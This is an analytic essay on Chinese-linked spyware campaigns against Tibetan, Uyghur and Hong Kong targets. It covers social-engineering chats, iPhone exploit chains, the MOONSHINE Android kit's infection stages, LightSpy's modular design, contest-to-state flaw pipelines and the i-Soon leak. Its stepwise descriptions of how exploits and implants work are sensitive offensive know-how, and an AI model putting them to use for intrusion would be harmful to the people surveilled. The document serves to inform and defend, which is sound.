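In the "Jason Wu" case, the attackers spent hours on a single phone. On the night of 12 to 13 November, a senior staff member at a Tibetan human rights group received a message from an unknown number. The sender said he was Jason Wu, head of the refugee team in Amnesty's Hong Kong office. Once the staff member replied, Wu brought up a recent self-immolation in Tibet. He wrote that Amnesty was preparing a report on human rights in China and that he was trying to verify what people had posted about the case on social media, which is an ordinary request for a Tibetan human rights worker to receive.

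Wu then sent a shortened link, and the staff member opened it. The exploit did not run, because the phone had a newer version of iOS. Wu kept talking and sent more links. Several hours later he wrote that contacts at the Central Tibetan Administration had confirmed the information, perhaps so the staff member would drop the matter.

A colleague at the same organisation heard from "Lucy Leung", supposedly a New York Times reporter looking for an interview. She sent a link to an iPhone exploit and pressed the colleague to open it. The colleague opened it on an Android phone, which the exploit could not harm, and Leung then sent a link to an Android exploit. The attackers evidently had both sets of tools ready and could switch between them during a chat.

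In May 2019 the attackers also tried to get into Google accounts. A member of the Tibetan parliament, who had received links targeting iPhones the previous November, got a WhatsApp message asking for confirmation of a news story. (Citizen Lab gives the date as 21 May in one place and 31 May in another.) One link in the message led to an Android exploit. The other led to an OAuth request for access to the politician's Gmail from an app called Energy Mail. The attackers had built a website advertising Energy Mail as a free email program, possibly to reassure anyone who looked it up. Updating the phone did not protect against this request, because the request did not rely on a flaw in the phone's software.

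### Why send an exploit that Apple had already fixed?

The iPhone links led to chain 3, which was four months out of date when "Jason Wu" sent it. Citizen Lab also could not get it to infect an iPhone SE running iOS 11.4, a version it should have worked on.

But an n-day costs almost nothing to send, and it can succeed if even one target has not updated. Suppose that one target in ten still had a vulnerable iPhone, a figure invented for this example, and that half of the targets clicked, roughly the rate Citizen Lab found. Each message would have a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 12 messages worked would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Even a much smaller chance would be worth some hours of chatting to get into a phone in the Dalai Lama's office and read the messages of everyone who wrote to its owner.

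The attackers had little to lose if they were caught. Their targets were fairly likely to report a suspicious link, and several did. TibCERT passed the messages to Citizen Lab, which obtained the exploit chain and reported it to Apple that same month, but the flaws it used had already been fixed.

This caution would also explain why they did not send a better exploit. The phone that "Jason Wu" tried to hack ran iOS 12.0.1, which chain 4 could attack. Apple did not yet know about two of the flaws in chain 4, and might have fixed them months earlier than it did if Citizen Lab had obtained a copy. Holding chain 4 back would therefore have made sense, but that is hard to reconcile with the attackers' willingness to put such exploits on public websites. Perhaps chain 4 was not finished in mid-November, or the people writing the messages did not have access to it, but the published evidence doesn't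 show which explanation is right.

### How MOONSHINE worked

The Android links led to a kit that Marczak and colleagues named MOONSHINE, because its developers had named its parts after alcoholic drinks. None of the eight exploits they saw in it was a zero-day, and the developers had clearly copied at least four of them from code that security researchers had published. The rest of the kit was more original.

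1. The target opens the link in an ordinary Android browser. A script on the page tries to open the same address again inside the Facebook app, which has its own built-in browser based on Google's Chrome.
2. The built-in browser reports its version number, and the attackers' server picks the exploit that matches. The eight exploits covered 27 of the 35 versions from Chrome 39 to Chrome 73. Whether or not the exploit works, the target ends up on a harmless page that the attackers have chosen.
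3. The exploit downloads a small program, the Loader, into the Facebook app's own folder. The Loader contacts the server, which tells it what to download next and which leftover files to delete.
4. The next program, Whisky, checks which app it is in and selects one of that app's library files, which hold code that the app loads when it needs it. Whisky overwrites the file with a program called Bourbon. The developers had picked libraries that the apps seldom use.
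5. When the target next opens Facebook, the app loads the altered file and so starts Bourbon. Bourbon unpacks the final implant, Scotch, which connects to the attackers' server and downloads additional modules.

The first module that Citizen Lab received could collect text messages, contacts, call records and the phone's location. The second could take photos and screenshots, record through the microphone and run commands on the phone.

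MOONSHINE did all this without taking over the phone. Android lets an app use the camera, microphone, contacts or location only if the owner has given it permission. Many people give Facebook or Facebook Messenger most of these permissions so they can send photos or make calls. Code running inside either app can use the same permissions, so the attackers needed one browser exploit and no kernel exploit. The owner also saw no new app or suspicious request for microphone access.

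The MOONSHINE implant could only do what its host app was allowed to do. When Citizen Lab infected a test phone, the server requested its text messages, location, contacts and call records, but each request failed because the implant lacked permission. Nor could it normally have read another app's private files, such as WhatsApp's message database. By contrast, Beer (2019) found that the iPhone attackers had used their control of the kernel to give their implant whatever permissions they liked, including access to the phone's location without asking the owner. But the iPhone implant disappeared when the phone restarted, while MOONSHINE started again whenever the target opened the infected app.

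Some of MOONSHINE's code targeted the Chinese apps WeChat and QQ. The server Citizen Lab tested had no exploits for either, so that code may have been unfinished, or the attackers may have kept it for other targets. Many exiles use WeChat to talk to relatives in China, so the code doesn't show that the developers meant to hack people inside the country.

### Two versions of the iPhone implant

The implant that Citizen Lab obtained in November 2018 was clearly related to the one Google described. Parts of the two programs had the same names and structure, and both sent stolen data without encryption, but the version Google described could do much more.

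| | Citizen Lab's version, November 2018 | Google's version, published August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps whose data it took by default | 7, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Gmail and Twitter | The same 7 plus Facebook, Skype, WeChat, Outlook, Yahoo Mail and NetEase Mail Master |
| Orders it accepted from the server | Only a list of apps to copy data from | 18 commands, of which 15 worked |
| Apple's own Mail app | Not collected | Collected |
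| Further requests for location, contacts or messages | Not possible after the first upload | Possible at any time |

The earlier version also contained unused code, including functions for finding data from the encrypted email service ProtonMail. Its programmers had apparently started these features but not yet connected them to the rest of the program. They had finished the code that reports whether the phone is on Wi-Fi or mobile data, which matters to a spy because a large upload over the mobile network can trigger a data-use warning from the phone company.

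Marczak and colleagues are probably right that the first implant is an early version of the second, which means that the attackers were using unfinished spyware on the Dalai Lama's staff and other Tibetan leaders. It is less certain when the spyware was improved. Google reported the flaws behind the attacks to Apple on 1 February 2019, so the programmers may have added most of the commands over the winter. But the better version could already have existed in November if the attackers sent the Tibetans an old implant along with an old exploit, or deliberately kept their best spyware away from people likely to show it to researchers.

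The exploits grew in a similar way. Google Project Zero found that chain 3's code looked up many system functions that it never used. The programmers seemed to add to this list without removing anything, and some of the unused entries may have been left over from earlier exploits. So the attackers kept extending a set of tools as they used it, rather than starting from scratch with each operation.

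Marczak and colleagues warn of surveillance tools "developed and honed with the unwitting aid of civil society targets". The two implants are fairly good evidence for "developed", since somebody used an unfinished version on real people. It is harder to show that the attacks on Tibetans helped to improve the spyware. None of the known attempts succeeded, so the developers could not have learned from them how the implant behaved on a victim's phone, though they could have learned which messages people answered and which links they opened. The choice of targets also suggests that the attackers wanted the information for its own sake. Someone who only needed to test spyware would be unlikely to start with the Dalai Lama's private office, where the staff had dealt with Chinese hackers for ten years.

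### One operator, or several who shared tools

Marczak and colleagues judged that the attacks reported by Google, Volexity and Citizen Lab were probably the work of one operator or of a closely coordinated group. They based this on the links already described, which are not equally strong. Citizen Lab's case shared an exploit chain and an implant with Google's, and a domain with Volexity's.

The exploit chain is the most certain match, because Apple confirmed it for everything after the browser stage. The browser exploit also appeared to match one that Google had described. But this shows only that the attackers had the same tool. Investigators would find the same evidence if someone had sold chain 3 to two unconnected customers. The chain was also out of date by November 2018, so its owners would have had less reason to keep it to themselves.

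The implant was not a public tool, and whoever attacked the Uyghur websites had a fuller version of the one used against the Tibetans. Both versions therefore came, directly or indirectly, from the same programmers, who could still have been working for more than one customer.

The domain is better evidence about the people running the attacks, because they used it to carry them out. Citizen Lab found the iPhone exploit on one subdomain, an address under the main domain. Volexity had found a different subdomain in the code of a hacked Uyghur website, and *IoC extracted from volexity.com blog post Digital Crackdown* (jipegit, 2019) lists it among the firm's technical findings. Whoever controls a domain decides what its subdomains do, so two groups could not easily have shared it unless they cooperated or rented their servers from the same supplier. But Volexity believed that at least two groups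 had hacked the Uyghur sites, so the domain's presence on one of them doesn't by itself show which group put it there. Citizen Lab connects the domain with Evil Eye.

jipegit's list also suggests a link between the Android attacks. In Volexity's case, the phone downloaded a program called "loader" from a server folder with the same name as the one MOONSHINE used. The names are too generic to prove much, but the resemblance is probably more than chance. Bambenek treated MOONSHINE as the Android malware of the whole campaign, and CERT-EU noted that attackers had earlier used the malware from the Uyghur sites to monitor Tibetans.

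Volexity had no technical evidence connecting its case to Google's, but it noticed that three of Evil Eye's domains stopped working shortly after Google published its posts. At about the same time, most of the malicious scripts disappeared from the Uyghur sites, and Google began to show warnings about some of those sites in its search results. The timing is suggestive, but any group running a similar operation would have had good reason to shut it down that week. The evidence linking the two cases therefore comes mostly from the Tibetan messages.

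MOONSHINE and the iPhone tools are connected because "Lucy Leung" sent both to the same person. This is convincing evidence that one operator used both, but it reveals very little about who made them. Citizen Lab found no shared code or servers, and only the iPhone exploit reached the phone in encrypted form. An attack cannot be attributed to a particular group just because it used MOONSHINE. Trend Micro's *MOONSHINE Exploit Kit and DarkNimbus Backdoor Enabling Earth Minotaur's Multi-Platform Attacks* describes a group using an updated version by 2024. Dark Reading's *'Earth Minotaur' Exploits WeChat Bugs, Sends Spyware to Uyghurs* reports that the researchers found no connection between that group and POISON CARP.

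Later events made it more plausible that the iPhone attacks were a single operation. SecurityWeek reported that, from January 2020, Volexity saw Evil Eye use Uyghur websites to attack iPhones with a new version of its implant. The attackers delivered the exploit with IronSquirrel, a project for encrypting exploits on their way to the browser. The people who wrote to the Tibetans in 2018 had used code based on the same project. IronSquirrel is publicly available, so this overlap would mean little on its own, but it adds to the other similarities.

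Researchers have since become less careful to distinguish one operator from several. Lookout (2022) treats POISON CARP, Evil Eye and Earth Empusa as three names for one group. Citizen Lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025) says that the three investigations of 2019 discovered "an advanced Chinese hacking campaign", in the singular. This may well be right, but Citizen Lab's conclusion in 2019 was less firm.

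The main evidence for Chinese involvement is the choice of victims. Few governments other than China's would want to watch both Uyghur readers abroad and the Dalai Lama's staff. CERT-EU also cited the cost of so many techniques and zero-days when it called state involvement almost certain. That argument is stronger for the iPhone chains than for MOONSHINE, which used copied exploits. In 2023 Volexity wrote, with high confidence, that the group it now called EvilBamboo was acting in the interest of the Chinese state. That wording doesn't specify whether the group's members were intelligence officers or contractors. A contractor supplying several government customers could explain the shared exploit chain and related implants, and also the shared domain if it ran the servers.

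## Where the exploits came from: published research, contests and contractors

Other people had discovered some of the flaws that the attackers used against Uyghurs and Tibetans. The attackers took at least half of MOONSHINE's exploits from code that researchers had published, and the last of their five iPhone chains used a flaw that had already won someone a prize at a contest in China. The iPhone case is easier to trace because the dates of the contest, the report to Apple and the fix are all known.

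### One iPhone flaw, three finders

On 17 November 2018 Qixun Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, won $200,000 at the first Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in China. He used an exploit he called Chaos to take control of an up-to-date iPhone, which only had to open a web page. Brandon Azad of Google's Project Zero independently found the kernel flaw that Chaos used and reported it to Apple on 6 December. Apple fixed it on 22 January 2019, 66 days after the contest, and credited both researchers.

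The attackers used this flaw in chain 5. Beer calls the episode a "three way collision", meaning that three parties had the same flaw. The term doesn't specify how the third party got it, but independent discovery is plausible because the faulty code had been on every iPhone since 2014, any sandboxed app could reach it, and Azad found it without help from the contest.

The similarity between Zhao's exploit and the attackers' is better evidence of a common source than the shared flaw alone. The flaw was in how iOS handled vouchers, small objects that programs attach to the messages they send each other. An exploit for it needs thousands of separate vouchers, but iOS normally keeps only one copy of vouchers with the same contents. Azad solved this by putting different data into each one. Zhao and the attackers both used a special type of voucher that iOS always treats as unique, and set it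 up in exactly the same way. Two good programmers might still have found the same shortcut independently.

Once the attackers had initial access to the kernel's memory, they reused the methods from their earlier exploit chains, so they would have needed only the first part of Zhao's work, or a description of it.

Beer does not say when the attackers first used chain 5. The copy that Google collected supports iOS 12.1.2, which came out on 17 December, so the programmer probably finished it at least a month after the contest. It doesn't support the repaired version, but that would be true whether the programmer finished before or after 22 January.

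The attackers had reason to replace chain 4 even though it still worked. Its sandbox escape used many parallel tasks to refill freed memory at the right moment, a technique that often fails, and the attackers then needed a second exploit for the kernel. Each added stage makes a chain less reliable. Hypothetically, if two stages each worked 70% of the time, both would work only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Chain 5 went straight from the browser to the kernel. The chain 4 code also supported nothing later than iOS 12.1, which Apple replaced on 5 December, so the attackers would have had to rework it anyway.

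The attackers may also have wanted to use the contest flaw before Apple fixed it. Zhao had demonstrated it in front of other people, so Apple was likely to hear of it soon. They could save the flaws in chain 4 for later because, as far as they knew, nobody else had found them.

### What American officials told MIT Technology Review

In May 2021 MIT Technology Review's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* gave an account of how the attackers got the flaw. According to the extract in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*, the US government had spotted, through surveillance, someone using the exploit on Uyghurs. It collected the full details, found that they matched Chaos and concluded that somebody had quickly passed the winning exploit to Chinese intelligence. It quietly told Apple, which had been tracking the attack and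 had come to the same view.

Of this account, Project Zero's posts establish only that the attackers exploited Zhao's flaw and that the two exploits resemble each other. The magazine relied on unnamed sources, who published none of their evidence, for its claims that someone handed over the code, that the attackers used it before Apple's fix, and that they worked for the Chinese state. Apple and Google declined to comment.

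The magazine also links the dates to Apple's September 2019 statement that the Uyghur websites had been attacking visitors for about two months. It takes those two months to be the 66 days between the contest and the repair. The lengths roughly match, but Apple did not say when its two months began or ended. Apple also said that it had fixed the flaws within ten days of learning about them. This is hard to reconcile with Apple already following the attack before 22 January, unless it meant only the chain 4 flaws that it fixed in February.

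Threatpost reports that Zhao emphatically denied any involvement. He told the magazine that he could not remember who had received his code after the contest, that it shared code with other people's exploits, and that the attackers had probably used their exploit after the patch came out. Threatpost counters that Google and Apple had documented earlier use, but Beer's post on chain 5 does not date any attack. Threatpost also cites Apple and US intelligence sources as saying that the exploits were the same. Apple had declined to comment, so Threatpost was presumably relying on someone else's account of Apple's view.

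Zhao's timeline is possible but a little odd, because it would mean the attackers moved from a chain with two unpatched flaws to one whose main flaw Apple had just fixed. They might still have switched for reliability, since many people take weeks to update. On balance, the handover seems the most likely explanation, given the shared shortcut and the rules on contest flaws already in force. Chinese law obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services when asked, and the organisers or the police could have passed on the code without Zhao's knowledge.

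If that happened, the campaign would have been cheaper to run, because whoever received the code already had the hardest part of an iPhone attack and only had to adapt it. MIT Technology Review estimates that such an exploit could sell for millions of dollars on the open market.

### The authors of MOONSHINE's exploits

Marczak and colleagues compared the eight exploits in MOONSHINE with published research and identified who wrote four of them. Each CVE number in the table below identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of security flaws.

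| Chrome versions attacked | Flaw | Who found the flaw | Who wrote the exploit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39–40, 42–49 | CVE-2016-1646 | Guang Gong (Qihoo 360) and Wen Xu (KeenTeam) | Kai Kang (Tencent) |
| 50 | CVE-2016-5198 | Keen Security Lab (Tencent) | Unknown, but much of it matches Kang's code |
| 51–55 | CVE-2017-5030 | Brendon Tiszka | Unknown |
| 56–58 | CVE-2017-5070 | Not named | Qixun Zhao (Qihoo 360) |
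| 62–63 | CVE-2018-6065 | Not named | Mark Brand (Google Project Zero) |
| 68–69 | CVE-2018-17463 | Samuel Groß | Unknown |
| 70 | CVE-2018-17480 | Guang Gong (Qihoo 360) | Unknown |
| 71–73 | CVE-2019-5825 | Keen Security Lab (Tencent) | Exodus Intelligence |

The opening summary of *Missing Link* lists a different flaw, CVE-2018-17480, for Zhao's code. This seems to be a mistake, because the link beside it leads to his code for the 2017 flaw, which is the one listed in the table.

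Zhao's name therefore comes up in both the iPhone and the Android attacks, but this is less suspicious than it looks, because he had put the Chrome code on his public GitHub page, where anyone could copy it. The attackers took Brand's code from Google's bug tracker in the same way, and nobody suspects Google of helping them. The number of Chinese researchers in the table mostly reflects how good Chinese teams were at finding browser flaws.

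A contestant had exploited the Chrome 70 flaw at the Tianfu Cup, so at least two flaws from the contest ended up in this group's tools. But the Chrome flaw was no longer a zero-day when Citizen Lab saw the exploit, and nobody knows who wrote that exploit or when the attackers got it. They could have got it from the contest, or someone could have developed it from Google's fix.

Exodus Intelligence, an American company that researches software flaws, found its exploit by reading the public log of changes to Chrome's JavaScript engine, which included a repair that Google had not yet sent to users. iPhone owners faced similar delays with WebKit fixes. Exodus published a working exploit in April 2019, so for a time anyone could download code to attack an up-to-date copy of Chrome. The first Tibetans had received their messages the previous November, so MOONSHINE's developers must have added this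 exploit later, evidently because they were following published research to keep the kit current.

Both cases complicate the proving-ground claim, because the known exploits began elsewhere. Contestants and security researchers had developed them on ordinary phones and browsers, often for prizes or to get flaws fixed, before the attackers used them on Uyghurs and Tibetans. The attackers may still have used these communities to improve the spyware that followed.

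### How Chinese rules direct flaws to the state

Until 2017 Chinese teams dominated Pwn2Own, an international contest that passes every winning flaw to the product's maker. Dustin Childs, who helps run it, says in a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal (2025) that Chinese companies won its top title at every event from 2016 until they stopped coming. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, called such victories "imaginary" in an interview with the news site Sina. He said a flaw could no longer be used once hackers had shown it abroad. He wanted the flaws and the people who found them to "stay in China", where others would recognise their "strategic value".

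No Chinese team competed at Pwn2Own in 2018. The written rule is narrower than the government ban that most news reports describe. China's internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, issued it on 5 June 2018, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in full as *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*. The notice requires people working on major state or military security projects to report to the police if they enter foreign contests. (CSET's introduction says they need police approval, which is a stronger requirement.) The notice also forbids contestants to give foreign organisations any flaws that may endanger national security or the public interest.

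On paper, a researcher with no government work could still compete at Pwn2Own in Vancouver. But the contest requires entrants to hand over the flaws they use, and an unknown way into Windows or the iPhone could easily count as a matter of national security. MERICS's *Chinese hackers are expected to put their country first* treats the restriction as closing foreign contests to Chinese hackers, which is what happened in practice.

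For contests inside China, the notice requires that flaws that may endanger national security or the public interest be reported promptly to the police and other departments. It says the product's maker should also be told. It doesn't specify who must be told first, although Bloomberg describes the rule as requiring a report to the government before anyone else. The Tianfu Cup opened five months later. The police could therefore have obtained Zhao's code legally in November 2018, even if the organisers also told Apple promptly, and the notice didn't stop them from passing it to hackers while Apple worked on a fix. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that this is what the rule meant in practice.

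In 2021 China extended the principle from contests to everyday research. According to Bloomberg, rules that took effect that year require flaws found by Chinese researchers to be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules restrict companies from sharing the details until the government has had a chance to address them, and offenders face heavy fines or prosecution. If Apple took as long to fix a flaw as it did with the one in chain 5, an agency that learned of it within 48 hours could have about two months to use it.

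How often anyone does so is unknown. A spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rules "aim to prevent the leakage and unauthorized disclosure" of information about flaws and explicitly support telling the makers, including foreign ones. That doesn't contradict the critics, who object that the state learns of the flaws early, whoever else is told. New America's *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)* mentions signs that the operators of China's national database of flaws were altering public data to hide the intelligence agencies' review of them. This is more specific evidence of what happens in practice, though it predates the 2021 version of the rules.

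Other governments collect flaws too. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on Chinese cyber policy, pointed out to Bloomberg that the US National Security Agency and the CIA keep flaws secret to attack foreign systems. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the NSA. But the NSA does not force private researchers to report what they find, Childs told Bloomberg. The Chinese state can require people to hand over flaws that American agencies would have to discover or buy.

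### The Tianfu Cup returns

The contest grew quickly at first, and in 2021 contestants earned $1.9 million for exploits against products including Windows, Chrome and the iPhone. It did not take place in 2022, came back in 2023 with a focus on Chinese products, and then paused for another two years. According to a summary of SecurityWeek's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*, it returned on 29 and 30 January 2026 with the Ministry of Public Security as organiser. The police's role had grown since 2018, when they were entitled to a report on dangerous flaws from the contest.

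The organisers of the 2026 contest blocked foreign visitors from its website and removed the public material, but researchers had already saved the list of targets. According to VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*, the list included the iPhone 17, Chrome and Safari, and the prizes totalled one million yuan, or about $140,000. That is less than a tenth of the 2021 total and less than Zhao won by himself in 2018. Contestants who give up a valuable iPhone exploit for a share of that sum presumably have reasons other than the prize money for taking part.

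Qihoo 360 won the contest with a system of AI agents that hunts for software flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the system contributed to about half of the flaws the company identified there. The system has found close to 1,000 flaws, more than 50 of them serious, in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. The company says the system took minutes to find an Office flaw that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. Its claim about a Windows flaw is less convincing, because Microsoft credits that discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea.

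In April 2026, 360 described AI as "the core engine of vulnerability discovery" in announcements that Bloomberg quoted and Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted. By June, Zhou was presenting a newer model as China's answer to Mythos, Anthropic's model that finds and exploits flaws on its own. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026) reports his count of 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. Zhou put his company's models 20 to 30% behind American ones.

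Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who follows these contests, thinks the reporting rules may matter more than that gap. When the rules took effect, finding a flaw still took a skilled person weeks, which limited how many reports the state received. A company whose software finds hundreds of flaws has to report those too. The government may struggle to use so many, but it will have far more to choose from.

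### What the i-Soon leak shows about contractors

Someone has to turn a software flaw recorded in a ministry's files into a working attack before it can be used to hack anyone. In February 2024 an unknown person posted internal documents from the Chinese security contractor i-Soon on GitHub. Tech Newsday's *Leaked documents may show the inside of China’s hacking strategy* (2024) reports that there were more than 500 documents, and that SentinelOne researchers counted the police ministry, the Ministry of State Security and the army among the firm's clients. According to HarfangLab, the company was founded in Shanghai in 2010 and its research subsidiary in Chengdu in 2015.

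*Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen, 2024) examines most closely what the leak reveals about exploits. In one chat, i-Soon's two founders discuss code they want from the Tianfu Cup. They say that the Ministry of Public Security obtained it and passed it to the Jiangsu provincial police. Their contacts told them that the police in the city of Wuxi had it next. They add that the ministry gives flaws to Jiangsu and other "strong provinces" every year.

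The police often receive only a proof of concept, code that demonstrates a flaw but may do no more than crash the device. Local police can give these "semi-finished" flaws to companies to complete, which i-Soon's chief executive compares to a group writing assignment. Provincial police also break into targets for the cities below them and hand over the access. The founders mention that iPhone flaws are among the hardest to make usable.

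This is good evidence that a route from the contest to police hackers existed. Two people in the trade were privately discussing something they wanted, and they had little reason to invent it. But they were repeating what contacts had told them, and Bernsen warns that the leak is "not a perfectly reliable source". Bernsen's summary calls the route both confirmed and likely, and "likely" is the better word. The chat also doesn't show that Zhao's exploit took this route in 2018, because the founders were talking about the police, while the American officials said that the exploit went to Chinese intelligence. A 2021 US indictment describes a similar arrangement on the intelligence side, in which provincial officers of the Ministry of State Security supplied malware to a front company in Hainan.

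i-Soon itself was no elite outfit. It had around 100 employees and claimed revenue of 70 million yuan ($9.7 million) in 2021, but one of its engineers wrote in 2022 that only four or five people in the department could actually break into systems. It sold its clients remote access trojans, programs that control an infected device from a distance, as well as social media monitoring and training. For flaws it relied partly on other firms. One of them, NoSugarTech, charged it by the use for an exploit against the Chinese chat app QQ.

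A market like this makes it more plausible that the exploits and the carelessly written implant in the iPhone attacks came from different suppliers. But no evidence so far ties i-Soon to those attacks, and the five exploit chains share so many methods that one team probably wrote most of their code.

In the contracts, the police in Haikou and an army unit in Hubei both asked i-Soon for regular copies of particular people's mailboxes. Other work involved breaking into organisations in South Korea, Thailand, Vietnam, India and the United Kingdom. Police forces that watch people at home and agencies that spy abroad were thus buying from the same small firm, which could use what it learned from one client's work for another.

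Larger security companies were also involved. Qihoo 360 invested in i-Soon in 2018, the year Zhao won the Tianfu Cup. In another chat, two senior i-Soon employees say that their firm can buy data from Qihoo 360 to match QQ accounts to devices and so to real names, with mixed success. If this is true, people who installed an antivirus program for protection were helping to identify the targets. Another backer, Qi Anxin, helps organise the contest and owns Pangu Team, a group known for phone exploits. Pangu gave a public talk on a Mac flaw before attackers used the flaw in Hong Kong in 2021. Also in 2021, Facebook traced some of Evil Eye's Android malware to two Chinese companies, which is more direct evidence that contractors took part in the Uyghur campaigns than anything in Bernsen's analysis.

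In March 2025, US authorities charged several i-Soon employees with hacking at the direction of Chinese intelligence agencies. China rejects the allegations. Earlier charges of this kind had mixed results. After the FBI named members of Chengdu 404, a rival firm, in 2020, i-Soon's founders chatted about the accused as if they were friends they drank with. At least one Chengdu 404 researcher later sent i-Soon a CV. Hackers take their methods with them when they change employers, so similar code in two campaigns may mean only that the same person worked on both.

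## Attacks on Hong Kong users from 2020, and the LightSpy spyware

In January 2020, after months of mass protests in Hong Kong, hackers began spreading links to news pages that attacked the iPhones of people who opened them. The pages installed new spyware called LightSpy. Its developers have kept adding to it, and in August 2026 two researchers traced it to a small software company in Shenzhen, the mainland city that borders Hong Kong.

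### Links on Hong Kong forums, 2020

Kaspersky found one of the hostile pages on 10 January, according to Securelist's *iOS exploit chain deploys LightSpy feature-rich malware*. Trend Micro's data suggests that links to such pages had been circulating in Hong Kong since 2 January, though the company could not tell where the attackers had posted them. The pages were copies of real news articles with a hidden frame that loaded the exploit. Trend Micro's *Op Poisoned News Targets Hong Kong Users with Malware in Mobile News* describes a second kind of page, which the company noticed on 19 February. These pages displayed the real news site, while one hidden frame counted visitors and another loaded the exploit.

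The attackers posted links to these pages on four popular Hong Kong forums, using accounts they had just registered. Each post had the headline and pictures of a news story, usually one about sex or Covid-19. On 20 March they tried a more political lure, a supposed schedule of protests. Trend Micro published *Operation Poisoned News* (2020) on 24 March, and Kaspersky published *LightSpy spyware targets iPhone users in Hong Kong* (2020) on 27 March.

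This was a one-click attack, although both companies called it a watering hole. The attackers had not altered the forums or the news sites, and readers were at risk only if they opened a link to a page the attackers had built. Still, the attackers didn't have to pick out victims or talk to them.

Neither company said how many phones the attackers hacked. Trend Micro concluded that the attackers wanted to hack as many as possible. The lures are consistent with that, since a headline about sex attracts both supporters and opponents of the protests.

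An Android campaign in 2019 was more clearly aimed at protesters. Someone advertised apps in public Telegram channels about Hong Kong. Trend Micro obtained one of the apps, a protest calendar containing spyware that the company named dmsSpy. The spyware collected contacts, text messages, the phone's location and the names of stored files. The operators had left their server in debugging mode, which let Trend Micro see functions missing from the sample, such as taking screenshots and installing more apps.

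dmsSpy used the same web domain as one of the iPhone pages, with different subdomains, and Trend Micro attributes both campaigns to one group. This is a reasonable conclusion, because two unrelated groups are unlikely to have ended up sharing a domain with a name about revolution in Hong Kong.

### Two flaws that Apple had already fixed

The exploit chain worked on iPhones from the 6S to the X running iOS 12.1 or 12.2. It used one browser flaw and one kernel flaw, and Apple had fixed both before the campaign began.

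The browser flaw was in the part of Safari that translates web pages' code into faster instructions. To do this, Safari assumes that certain data will not change type. A hostile page could break that assumption, so that Safari treated a memory address as a number, or a number as an address. The attackers could then read and change the browser's memory. Apple fixed the flaw without announcing it, and nobody gave it a CVE number.

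Ned Williamson of Google's Project Zero had found the kernel flaw, CVE-2019-8605. Apple fixed it in iOS 12.3 in May 2019, accidentally reopened it in iOS 12.4 in July and closed it again in August. The attackers did not exploit it in iOS 12.4 because their code did not support versions later than iOS 12.2.

The attackers also saved themselves most of the work by using public code. *Operation Poisoned News*, a Trend Micro technical report by Cao, Chen and colleagues, shows that the kernel exploit matches code from a public project for jailbreaking iPhones. Other people had also published exploits for Zhao's voucher flaw, so anyone could download one by the time of the Hong Kong campaign.

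Anyone who had updated to iOS 12.3 or later was safe from this chain. Trend Micro wrote that the necessary updates had been available for more than a year, but that can't be right for people on iOS 12.2, which came out on 25 March 2019, less than a year before Trend Micro's post. Tencent, which owns the chat apps WeChat and QQ, told Trend Micro that only a very small percentage of its users still had the vulnerable versions.

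### How LightSpy works

The exploits were ordinary, but the spyware was better designed than the implant from the Uyghur websites. LightSpy has a core program that does little spying itself. It loads separate modules, each of which does one job. Cao and colleagues describe how this worked on the iPhone:

1. Once the exploits have taken over the kernel, a first program downloads the other parts and starts a loader.
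2. The loader decrypts its settings, which include the address of the attackers' server, and starts the core, called Light.
3. Light creates a small database for its settings, the operators' orders, scheduled tasks and the list of modules. The database also has separate settings for Wi-Fi and mobile data, presumably so that large uploads can wait for Wi-Fi.
4. Light connects to the server and loads the modules.
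5. When the operators send an order, Light passes it to the right module. Each type of order has its own number.

Trend Micro lists 12 LightSpy modules. Three of them took data from WeChat, QQ and Telegram. Others collected the phone's location, saved passwords, browser history, or contacts, texts and call records. One managed files, another ran any command the operators sent, and another looked for other devices on the same local network. None of the 12 recorded sound. LightSpy can now record sound, film through the camera and record the screen, according to Antipov (2026), in *Купи шпиона по подписке* ("Buy a spy by subscription"), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab.

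This design lets the developers target a new chat app by writing only one module. The database records each module's version and whether Light should update or delete it, so operators can also change what the spyware does on a phone they have already hacked. To move to a new operating system, the developers need a new core and new versions of the modules that depend on that system, but they can keep their server software and numbered orders. For example, Candid.Technology reports that the later Mac version collects much the same information about the device, except for the identification numbers that only phones have.

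Modules are also convenient for spyware sellers, who can give different customers different sets. But investigators can't determine LightSpy's full abilities from one infected phone, because a sample contains only the modules the server sent.

The choice of apps is a little strange for a campaign against Hong Kong. Trend Micro's list includes Telegram, which protesters relied on heavily, but not WhatsApp, which most people in the city use. It also includes WeChat and QQ, which are more important on the mainland. Trend Micro took the modules as a sign that the attackers were after chat apps popular in Hong Kong. It seems at least as likely that the developers had built LightSpy partly to watch people in mainland China, and that whoever ran the Hong Kong campaign used the existing modules.

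### The hacked Hong Kong websites of 2021

In late August 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group found watering hole attacks in Hong Kong. Attackers had altered the websites of a media outlet and of a prominent pro-democracy labour and political group to attack visitors' iPhones and Macs. Google published its findings that November.

The Mac attack worked on Catalina, then the previous version of macOS. It first exploited a browser flaw that Apple had fixed early in 2021, then a kernel flaw, CVE-2021-30869. The kernel flaw could give the attackers full control by causing the kernel to treat one type of object as another. Apple did not fix the kernel flaw in Catalina until 23 September 2021, so it was a zero-day for Catalina users when Google found the attack.

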